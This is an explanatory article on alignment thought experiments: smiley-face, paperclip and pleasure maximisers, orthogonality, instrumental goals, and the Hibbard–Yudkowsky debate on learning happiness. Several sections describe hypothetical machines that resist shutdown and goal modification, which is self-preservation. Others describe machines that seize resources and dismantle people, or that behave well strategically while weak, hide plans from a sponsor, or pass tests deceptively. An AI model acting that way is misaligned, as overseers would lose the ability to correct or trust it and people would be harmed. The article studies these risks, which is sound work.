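# Smiley-face, pleasure and paperclip maximisers: the simple-goal examples in AI alignment

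## What a simple-goal maximiser is

A simple-goal maximiser is an imagined machine that pursues one easily stated aim, such as smiles, paperclips or its own reward, without limit. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, use such machines to argue that a harmless-sounding aim can end in disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a short version in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). Programmers build a machine that learns values from examples, and they show it happy, smiling people labelled as high-value events. At first the machine makes people smile, and the programmers conclude that the method works. Once it is intelligent enough to invent molecular manufacturing, it fills the universe with molecule-sized smiley faces, which it can make without people. The machine has the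 same goal throughout, but pleasing people was the best way to produce smiles only while it was weak. Its early good behaviour was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave later.

### The parts of the machine

The machine in this story is a maximiser, an agent that always picks the action it expects to raise its score most, however high the score already is. A satellite navigation system does something similar on a small scale when it returns the route with the lowest predicted travel time. The score comes from a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number so that an agent can rank them. Someone who marks each flat on a shortlist out of ten and takes the one with the highest mark is using a crude utility function. The numbers matter most when aims compete. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considers a robot that plays both chess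 and checkers, which needs some weighting of the two games before it can decide what to do next.

Write U for the utility function and π for a policy, meaning a complete plan of action. The maximiser then chooses

π* = argmax E[U | π]

which is the policy with the highest expected utility. Two separate things enter the calculation. The expectation E depends on the agent's beliefs about what would follow from each policy, while U depends only on its goal. An agent can therefore improve its beliefs enormously and leave its goal exactly as it was.

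Omohundro expects advanced machines to take this form because, by a theorem from economics, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and gain nothing in return, even by its own standards. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles, burning fuel on trips that each look like an improvement. Omohundro argues that a self-improving machine would look for such flaws in itself and remove them. The pressure to do so may be weaker than he supposes. Discussing the similar case of incoherent beliefs, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent which never expects to meet anyone able to exploit the flaw has little reason to repair it.

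A trained system need not be a maximiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally do not search either. The simple-goal examples assume a machine that does search, and they leave open whether a given training method would produce one.

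Smiles are a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Schools use exam marks as a stand-in for learning, and a pupil who memorises past papers raises the marks without learning much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at reaching its goals in nearly all fields, including engineering, persuasion and scientific research. A chess program on a phone already has that kind of lead, but only in chess. A superintelligence that maximised smiles could exploit the gap between smiles and happiness as far as physics allows, much further than a pupil can exploit the gap between marks and learning.

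### The orthogonality thesis

Every example in the family depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out good judgement about what is worth wanting. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the claim by imagining that aliens offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and searching for the plan with the highest figure. A machine could do the same without being paid, because its utility function counts paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is only that some such machine is possible. The strong form adds that the machine need not be twisted, inefficient or otherwise handicapped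 by its goal. Both forms concern the whole range of possible designs, and Yudkowsky allows that a particular architecture may suit some goals and not others.

A philosopher who thinks that moral knowledge motivates by itself has grounds to reject the orthogonality thesis, because on that view a machine that fully understood what is right would be moved to do it. Bostrom replies that the thesis could still hold if a machine can plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty a full grasp of moral facts requires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who will accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on another day. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan flawlessly. This reply depends on a narrower sense of "intelligence" than the ordinary one. Yudkowsky accepts that, arguing that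 a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors is just as powerful whether or not it counts as intelligent. The narrow sense is the useful one for predicting what a machine would do, but it doesn't settle whether moral truths exist.

### Instrumental goals

The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that cares only about paperclips. Such a machine would be dangerous because of its instrumental goals, which are goals pursued only as a means to a final goal. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom explains that a paperclip machine would have reason to stop people switching it off, because switching it off would mean fewer paperclips. It would also have reason to collect resources, including the atoms in human bodies. His 2012 paper lists five aims that serve nearly any final goal: survival, keeping the final goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and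 more resources. Yudkowsky illustrates the least obvious of these, keeping the final goal unchanged, by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he objects to murder now and foresees that the pill would lead him to commit it. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a modification that made it value human welfare, because the modified machine would make fewer paperclips.

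A simple-goal maximiser can seek power and survival without a separate urge for either. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of alignment, points out that airline passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they love buying tickets. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is off, and it breaks into other computers because copies of itself can play more chess.

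People disagree about how widely the argument applies. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to look beyond the board. This is correct about an ordinary chess engine, which searches over positions and has no representation of its own power supply. Omohundro's robot, however, predicts the effects of its actions in the physical world, and it is part of that world. According to Arbital, a machine can reason its way to acquiring computing power only if it first represents itself as a program that achieves more when it has more computing power.

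Arbital adds that the claim covers most goals but not all, and that designers could deliberately build a machine without the usual instrumental goals. A maximiser also needs more reason to choose a strategy than that it helps, because another strategy may help more. A $20,000 ticket and a $400 ticket would both get a traveller to San Francisco, and a maximiser would buy the $400 one. The most alarming step in the paperclip story, where the machine dismantles people, depends on the same kind of comparison. Trading peacefully with people would also yield paperclips, so the machine dismantles them only if that yields more. It plausibly does if nobody can oppose the machine. Bostrom concedes that rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands.

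### Specification error and learning error

A machine can acquire the goal of producing smiles in two ways. In a specification error, the goal that people wrote down or rewarded is not the goal they wanted. For example, the engineers reward smiles, and the machine learns to pursue smiles. In a learning error, training leaves the system with a goal other than the one it was trained on. For example, the engineers reward only real happiness, but every happy person in the training examples is smiling, and the machine learns to pursue smiles instead. Researchers call these errors outer and inner misalignment, terms that come from Hubinger and colleagues.

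Their toy example of a learning error is a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A rule that awards 1 for reaching anything red would give the same scores in all of those mazes, so nobody can tell from the scores which of the two goals the agent has acquired. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a new maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. There, the agent may go to the doors or, with equal skill, to the red objects.

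The same thing has happened in trained systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. Throughout training, going to the end of the level coincided with collecting the coin, but later it did not. The agent had learned to go to the end of the level, even though the reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give further examples from several domains in *Goal Misgeneralization* and stress that a correct specification did not prevent the error.

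Incompetence in unfamiliar conditions is a separate problem from pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts a system that acts incompetently in a new setting with one that competently pursues an unintended goal there. If both plan by predicting the results of their actions, better predictions would help the first but could make the second worse, because it would plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

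The two errors need different fixes. A better-written goal fixes a specification error but would not help the agent in the maze, whose designers had already written the right goal. Both errors can also occur in one system. Writers who use the simple-goal stories do not always say which error they mean, and readers have often guessed wrong. Many took the paperclip machine as a warning about badly chosen instructions, but Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a goal that arose inside the machine.

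### The members of the family

GreaterWrong's version of the LessWrong reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* sorts these machines by the kind of goal they have. Paperclips stand for morally neutral goals. Nobody fears paperclips or has strong feelings about them, so any horror in the outcome must come from the maximising. According to the entry, a worthier goal gives no protection, since a machine told to eliminate cancer could do so by vaporising everyone who might get it.

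Other goals are purely mathematical. A machine whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might still convert all available mass into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Because the final goal doesn't refer to matter, this example shows the effect of instrumental goals alone.

Smiles are one of the goals that stand in for human welfare. These goals look safest because the proxy and welfare rise together at first. Pleasure fits this group less well, because some people see it as the target itself rather than a proxy. According to a short definition on LessWrong, a machine programmed to maximise happiness might fill the universe with hedonium, a uniform substance in constant bliss, and some people consider that a good outcome.

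The entry's sorting leaves out the machine that pursues its own reward. Yudkowsky discussed this machine alongside the smile machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, users press a button when the system pleases them, and the system eventually fills the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing total reward. Omohundro's chess robot has a milder version of this problem if its utility function refers to the register that counts its wins, because adding to the register is easier than playing chess. Such a machine maximises a quantity inside itself, and the people who were supposed to supply that quantity become obstacles or irrelevant.

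### What a thought experiment can show

No one has built any of these machines in the form described. Writers use the stories to test inferences, not as evidence in the way that an experiment is. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is a proposed counterexample to the claim that intelligence brings good values with it, because it has the intelligence without the values. If such an agent is possible, the claim fails as a general rule, so anyone defending it has to find something impossible in the description. In Yudkowsky's account, the practical consequence is that people who make a mistake while trying to build a benevolent machine cannot count on it to become benevolent on its own.

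The stories about simple-goal maximisers do not show how likely such an AI is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation from the claim that it is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. A coherent description of a paperclip maximiser supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Counting possible minds does not establish the likelihood either. Yudkowsky observes that there are so many possible designs a million bits long that some mind among them will have nearly any property we name, but he grants that this argument would work for any property. Engineers also do not choose designs at random from that collection.

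Bostrom says that the logical possibility of giving a machine a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of human beings, does not make it easy in practice. He also makes the bolder claim that a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Whether this engineering claim is true depends on how people build AI systems and what their training methods produce.

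## The smiley-face maximiser: learning happiness from faces

The smiley-face maximiser began as a criticism of a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested that engineers could make superintelligent machines safe by teaching them to recognise and value human happiness. Yudkowsky argued that a machine built this way would destroy the world. The two debated this on mailing lists in 2003 and 2006, and in 2008 Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of his argument, which by then no longer depended on the molecular smiley faces that had made it famous.

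### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) introduces the proposal by criticising the laws of robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in 1942 to stop robots harming people. Hibbard thinks no set of laws can do this, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He prefers to give the machine values that make it want people to be happy, an attitude he calls unconditional love. A machine that learns by reinforcement needs values anyway, since it repeats behaviour that led to something good and drops behaviour that led to something bad. Hibbard's machine would learn from human happiness and unhappiness as an animal learns from food and pain.

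In Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the results into more complex machines as innate values. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and these predictions would also count as values. A machine advising on a painful medical treatment, for example, could weigh the patient's grimace today against the happiness it predicts for next year. Hibbard also includes predicted health and wealth as values.

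The article also warns against reducing the machine's values to a single number, a warning that summaries of the proposal tend to leave out. Hibbard writes that a machine that maximised average human happiness might learn behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people. If three people rate their happiness at 9, 8 and 1 out of ten, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 when the third person dies. Hibbard's model is a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy to the one who needs it most. He rejects rewarding the machine for being with people, because some people want to be left alone, but he thinks it could safely be rewarded when people want its company. It would then try to be attractive and would not force itself on anyone.

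Hibbard had therefore already noticed that what best satisfies a kind-sounding goal can be terrible, a lesson other writers later used his proposal to teach. But he did not apply that lesson to the recogniser. It also produces a score by rating how happy a face looks, and a powerful machine could search for unexpected ways to raise that score.

### The mannequins of 2003

In May 2003 Hibbard criticised the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted democratic governments to regulate the values of powerful machines, because companies would otherwise build machines that valued profit and armies would build machines that valued victory. Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that few people want to destroy the world, and that the frightening case is someone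 who gets the definitions wrong by accident. He later challenged Hibbard to name one regulation specific enough to enforce.

Hibbard offered a draft rule on 29 May. Any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would measure that happiness from faces, voices and body language. The rule left out the 2001 measures of health and wealth.

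Yudkowsky answered the same day that quintillions of "micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the rule, and so would a drug that kept everyone blissful. The mannequin is a better counterexample than the smiley face that replaced it in later versions of the story, because a mannequin can have a voice and posture as well as a face. Hibbard could say that his recogniser would detect that a smiley face lacks a voice and posture.

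In his reply of 30 May, Hibbard said that this machine was not intelligent at all, because he saw the essence of intelligence as a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of behaviour. A machine with a good model would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, which at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, then develops a rich attachment to her as it learns. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but nothing in his model of the world leads him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

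This reply treats the two parts of the maximiser's calculation as one. A better model of the world improves E, the machine's expectations about what its actions will lead to, but a hard-wired recogniser supplies U. If the recogniser gave mannequins the maximum score, a machine with an excellent model would know that mannequins have no friends or families, and also that making them is the easiest way to score. Hibbard presumably rejects the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. A machine that valued only the sound would not have that reason to reject it.

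The comparison with the baby would help Hibbard if learning changed the machine's values as well as its predictions, which can happen. The video-game agent that learned to go to the end of the level acquired an aim its designers had neither rewarded nor chosen. A machine that elaborated on simple values might likewise acquire friendship as an aim, or something else that happened to accompany smiles in training. Hibbard expects friendship because human babies develop this way, but evolution shaped their brains for life among other people.

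Hibbard also objected that the mannequin argument would work against any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one that ties value words to something a machine can observe. He was largely right, and it was a fair complaint against Yudkowsky, who had conceded earlier in the month that his own theory was incomplete and would eventually have to be stated in terms of physical things, sensory information and computations. But the argument still applies to Hibbard's proposal, even if it applies to many others too.

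### A galaxy of smiley faces

The molecular smiley faces reached a wider audience through Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2006) uses Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author expected. He asks whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it would, a superintelligence with that network for its values might fill all the available space in the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. His quotation from Hibbard ends just before the sentence about health and wealth, which is immediately followed by the warning about single numbers.

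The chapter leads up to this question with a story about tanks. The US Army supposedly wanted a neural network that could detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky has come across several versions of the story but never found an original source, so it is an illustration, not evidence. But the mistake it illustrates is real. Testing the network on photographs taken under the same conditions as the training set could not reveal that it had learned the wrong thing.

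In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the draft associated him with a kind of neural network he had never recommended, assumed a poor implementation of his idea, and criticised a version he had replaced in 2004. The complaint about implementation matters most. He argued that people who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that reads faces better than any human does, and that a smiley face would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the story is contradictory because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but cannot tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He concluded that Yudkowsky preferred "drama over reason".

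Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the tank story was about supervised learning in general, in which people supply labelled examples. Even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the weather from the same photographs. He also rejected the idea that a clever machine would look over its values, notice the mistake and ask for a correction. The machine is its code, rather than something separate that receives the code as orders, so whatever it uses to judge outcomes includes the mistake.

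On 7 June Hibbard asked him whether he meant that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it would produce intelligence but not friendliness. Hibbard thought the smiley-face story seemed to assume that reinforcement learning would produce intelligence everywhere except in the one component that recognises people.

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness, and that Hibbard had confused discriminating between things with classifying them. A superintelligence could certainly discriminate between a molecular smiley face and a human smile, since any computer can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels. Classifying them means deciding whether both belong in the group that the machine values, and nothing in the pixels determines that. If the army had wanted to detect cloudy weather, and the network had learned to detect tanks from the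 same photographs and labels, the programmers would have thought this just as stupid.

This answers the charge of contradiction, because a machine can know everything about the difference between a face and a drawing of a face and still value both. In the same way, a collector of teapots can see that a doll's-house teapot would not hold a cup of tea and still want it for her collection. Hibbard had some reason to read the chapter as he did, because it frames the problem as whether a network would put a face and a drawing of one in the same class, which sounds like a question about whether the network can tell them apart. The 2006 reply states the argument better than the published chapter.

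### Two ways to sort the same examples

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky develops this answer into a general argument about learning from examples. He begins by counting the possible concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with nearly twenty thousand digits. A concept such as "smile" sorts every possible image into a positive or a negative group, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts.

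An image of two black-or-white pixels can take only four forms, and there are 16 possible concepts, or ways to sort those four images into two groups. If a learner is given the right group for three of the images, two concepts still fit, and they differ on the fourth image. The same holds for large images. Each new label rules out half of the remaining concepts, but any unlabelled image is a smile under half of those that are left and not under the other half. A learner that relied on elimination alone would need a label for every possible image.

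Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some generalisations over others before they see any data, a tendency that researchers call inductive bias. The count shows that examples alone cannot fix the boundary of a concept, so where a learner draws the boundary also depends on its bias. It does not show that the bias will be a bad one. Children, for example, learn the word "smile" from a modest number of examples and mostly agree with adults about new cases.

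Yudkowsky then describes two small datasets. In the first, the training data, people have labelled three smiles as positive and eight other things as negative. The second contains eleven unlabelled items that the machine encounters after becoming a superintelligence. The table shows two ways of sorting all of them.

| Items | Label in training | Sorting that people want | Rival sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
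| Human smiles | Positive (3 examples) | Positive | Positive |
| Frowns | Negative (4 examples) | Negative | Negative |
| Cats | Negative (2 examples) | Negative | Negative |
| A boat and a car | Negative (1 example each) | Negative | Negative |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | None | Negative | Negative |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | Negative | Positive |

Both sortings agree with every label in the training data, so no test on those data could reveal which one the machine has learned. That depends on how it generalises. What people want determines which sorting is correct, and Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard overlooked how much his own wishes shaped his judgement. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, because he is thinking about what a machine should produce. Someone sorting paintings might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa, which is only paint, is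 smiling.

Anyone who has read the story can add pictures of smiley faces to the training data as negative examples, and Hibbard was right that even a simple network could then learn to exclude them. The harder cases are those that nobody has thought of, and some of these raise new moral questions. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled those pictures.

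Yudkowsky uses the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the mistaken hope that a network can learn a simple word such as "happy" or "good" from examples and then apply it in all the ways people need. He compares this to hoping to make a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. The comparison is less convincing now that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. But happiness is harder to learn from examples than chess, because no rules determine whether a strange new object is happy. The rules of chess determine who has won, so programmers can generate as many correctly labelled games as they like, including games that pass through very strange positions.

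### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a more careful version of Hibbard's complaint in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that a machine should not maximise happy faces, because the goal is too shallow to capture what its designers intended. But he thought that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but it would not do so because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

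Yudkowsky answered that even something deeply understood can be classified in more than one way. An apple is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and each description puts it in a different group. A superintelligence would know that the smile of someone with a badly burned face is an unusual case, but it could not work out from this whether to count the smile as positive. He also pointed out that Hibbard's plan used smiling faces to reinforce behaviour, so a machine that never confused smiles with happiness would still pursue smiles.

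Legg's point does weaken one part of the story. If intelligence brings good abstractions, a highly intelligent learner is likely to have a concept of happy people, and it is less plausible that all its concepts would group people with molecular drawings. This makes the right goal easier to find inside the machine. Someone still has to connect that concept to the machine's values, and Hibbard's first proposal instead connected those values to a recogniser trained in advance by simpler machines.

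### A perfect boundary

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard everything he asked for and supposes that the machine learns a concept covering exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would have no reason to make molecular smiley faces or mannequins. But once it had the technology, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

The machine in this version identifies smiles correctly, but its designers chose the wrong goal. More training examples would only make it more exact about which faces to copy. Making smiles the goal is a specification error from the beginning, even if the machine learns a perfect boundary around them. Better examples or a better learning method might correct a wrong boundary. In Hibbard's two-stage plan, a wrong boundary starts as a learning error in the simple recogniser and becomes a specification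 error when engineers hard-wire the recogniser into a stronger machine.

The version with copied faces is a fair objection to a machine that values smiles, but a less fair one to Hibbard, who wanted to recognise happiness from several signs and also count health. A person with a face wired into a grin is not healthy and would probably not sound happy. Using more signs makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. One commenter accepted Yudkowsky's general point but thought the molecular smiley faces were far too implausible to help it. He suggested a machine that drugs the water supply and leaves everyone deeply contented in a way nobody would have wanted beforehand. Such people could pass every test of face, voice and posture. Bostrom's later example of a machine told to make us smile returns to the simpler target of smiles.

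### Why the machine behaves well while it is weak

A weak machine built to maximise smiles behaves like one built to maximise happiness, because pleasing people is still its best way to get smiles. As Yudkowsky explained in 2006, the programmers can't correct the machine at this stage, because it never makes a molecular smiley face that they could frown at and label as a mistake. Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns count for very little compared with the enormous number of smiley faces it could produce.

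So far the machine has behaved well only because it had no better option, but it might also do so deliberately. In his 2003 message about the mannequins, Yudkowsky mentioned that the machine would appear to work for as long as it calculated that it could not win a fight with people. A commenter on *Magical Categories* went further, arguing that for a machine that simply adds up smiles, the smiles it gets from pleasing programmers are trivial beside those it could make later. Suppose, for illustration, that honest service produces a million smiles a year and that control of the world would eventually produce 10^30. The machine would give up a thousand years of honest service, or 10^9 smiles, to raise its chance of gaining control by one in a billion, an expected gain of 10^21 smiles. It would behave well mainly to keep the programmers' trust, and the commenter suggested that it might even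 claim to have understood the morality behind their training.

A machine that behaves well only because it lacks other options needs neither foresight nor any awareness that it is being tested. A machine that behaves well as a strategy must understand its situation, plan far ahead and care about smiles in the distant future. Programmers could try to expose the first kind of machine by giving it more options in a controlled test, but the second kind might recognise the test and go on behaving well.

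### Hibbard's revision

Hibbard had changed his design by the time the draft chapter appeared. His *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) argues that a fixed recogniser is unsafe in a changing world, especially one that intelligent machines are changing. It proposes two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and gets a reward when the people it currently recognises agree with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and gets a reward when the recogniser classifies people as happy. If the machine gave people a drug and classified them as happy, they could object, and the recogniser would learn from the objection.

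The 2004 paper also addresses some of the dangers Hibbard raised in 2001. The machine should give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it does not sacrifice people's future for immediate pleasure. It should give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, so that it concentrates on those who need help. To remove any motive for killing unhappy people, it should keep counting the dead at the lowest possible score. In the earlier example of three people, the death of the person at 1 would then change the scores to 9, 8 and 0, and the average would fall from 6 to about 5.7. Counting the dead this way could, however, give the machine a reason to prevent births, since everyone who is born will eventually die and be counted at the lowest score. In 2006 Hibbard added the condition that the machine should gain nothing from changing the number of people.

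That condition was one of six that Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to include in any fair test of the idea. The machine should also recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, keep relearning how to do so, and model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. He was too dismissive of the conditions on death and population, which block specific disasters, but the condition on accurate recognition assumes what was in dispute. Yudkowsky suggested that Hibbard ask for a machine that classifies as humans do, and Hibbard accepted the new wording.

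Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs. He argued that if intelligence does not let a machine see that molecular smiley faces are bad examples of happiness, it will not let the machine see that tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" are bad examples of human agreement. *Magical Categories* adds that the machine could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying that hydrogen atoms are happy. The recogniser would then accept hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, as happiness.

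Hibbard did not specify how the machine ranks plans, which determines whether it has an incentive to alter its own recogniser. If it ranks them by the rewards it will receive, it gains by changing the recogniser to reward something easy to obtain, such as hydrogen. If it ranks them by the recogniser's present standard, a future full of hydrogen has no value, so the machine has no reason to corrupt the recogniser. It might then also resist legitimate corrections, because they would change the standard too. Hibbard later worked on utility functions designed to remove an agent's incentive to corrupt its own measurements.

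Hibbard's best argument was in his last message, on 15 June 2006. He argued that people understand each other because they agree on a vast number of classifications, and that almost everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would therefore learn what they agree on. This is a good answer to the counting argument, because a learner that can keep asking people about new cases does not have to guess from a few old photographs which of perhaps 2^(2^65536) possible concepts they mean. Engineers have since trained language models on human approval on a large scale.

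The argument is weaker as an answer to the loudspeakers. Learning what people agree on lets the machine predict their answers, but doesn't give it the goal of getting those answers from people who are free to say no. While the machine is weak, it can get agreement only by asking, and the revised design has an advantage over the old one because people can correct the recogniser about cases nobody foresaw. A machine that could manufacture agreement, or decide who counts as human, could remove that advantage.

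Hibbard wrote in the same message that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He said his newer ideas were only "more likely" to produce a friendly machine, because he did not believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever. He returned to the question in a 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked.

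## The pleasure maximiser: hedonium and orgasmium

A pleasure maximiser is an imagined machine whose utility function measures how much pleasure there is. It answers the most obvious objection to the smile machine, that its designers rewarded a sign of happiness when they wanted happiness itself. Writers on alignment argue that a powerful machine with this goal would still replace human beings with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Unlike a galaxy of smiley faces, this outcome has defenders, because some philosophers' moral theory implies that a universe of hedonium would be the best result available.

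### From smiles to electrodes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) arrives at the goal of pleasure by trying to fix the goal of making people smile. Each fix leads to a new "perverse instantiation", his term for meeting a stated goal in a way that the people who set it would reject.

| Goal given to the machine | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles |
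| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make us happy | Implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres |
| Maximise our pleasure | Copies people's minds onto fast computers, gives them the digital equivalent of a drug and replays one minute of ecstasy for ever |

The first repair forbids one method, so the machine turns to a similar method that the wording still allows. The second, more ambitious repair replaces outward signs of approval with happiness itself as the goal. Bostrom supposes, for the sake of argument, that programmers can define happiness in code. The machine then chooses electrodes over friendship and good news because they produce the feeling more reliably. Once the goal is to maximise pleasure, even electrodes are too inefficient.

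Bostrom also describes a machine built to make its project's sponsor happy. Like the smile machine, it behaves well while it is weak. Once it is intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it does so. If the sponsor could still stop it, it hides the idea until he no longer can.

A method can surprise people without being perverse. An engineer who asks a program for a lighter bracket may be happy with a shape she would never have drawn. Whether the electrodes are a perverse instantiation therefore depends on what whoever set the goal wanted. If they wanted people to feel as good as possible and did not care how, the electrodes are not perverse.

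The worry is much older than AI. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions genies and King Midas, and says that the story "With Folded Hands" had applied the idea to machines by 1947. A member of the group pointed out that genies in fiction often twist a wish on purpose, to prove a point about rash wishing. Bostrom's machine does harm only because its goal gives it no reason to avoid harm.

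Bostrom offers the four bad goals only as illustrations, and they do not show that every goal is bad. He adds that even if we search hard for a perverse instantiation and find none, we should still worry that a superintelligence will find one. That is reasonable advice for an engineer, but it makes the claim hard to test, because no amount of failed searching would be enough to refute it. In a commentary on the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of so many remote possibilities. He thinks an advanced AI might or might not make outlandish outcomes probable.

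### Pleasure and a flourishing life

"Make us happy" leads to electrodes only if happiness is assumed to be a pleasant feeling. Hibbard had rejected that assumption eight years earlier. On 7 June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, a member of the mailing list where Hibbard was debating Yudkowsky, objected that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied with psychology's distinction between hedonic well-being (roughly, pleasure) and eudaimonic well-being (roughly, living a flourishing life). His machine would look for signs of long-term satisfaction with life and give less weight to immediate pleasure.

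Powell answered that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard said that most people would not recognise the result as satisfaction. They look for physical and social activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and a person lying still with a current running through her brain has none of these.

This is a good answer to the electrodes, but it requires Hibbard to give up pleasure as the goal. His machine would maximise a way of living, and a powerful machine might find easy substitutes for that too. It could alter people so that sorting buttons felt like meaningful work and any company felt like love. They would still be busy, sociable and talkative. The machine in Hibbard's revised design keeps learning from people, but that would help only until it altered them.

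Someone who really does mean pleasure can't object to the electrodes in Hibbard's way. Her only objection is that they are inefficient.

### How the machine gets from people to hedonium

Suppose the machine has an amount of energy E and can turn each unit of it into h units of pleasure. The total is

P = h × E

so the machine can collect more energy or get more pleasure out of each unit. Whatever uses energy without adding pleasure lowers h.

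A pleasure maximiser would get rid of human bodies early on. A resting person uses about 100 watts, of which the brain takes about 20, so four-fifths of the energy keeps the rest of the body alive. A computer running a copy of the brain would have no body to support. It also wouldn't need to simulate breakfast or a walk to work, so Bostrom's machine records a single minute of bliss and repeats it.

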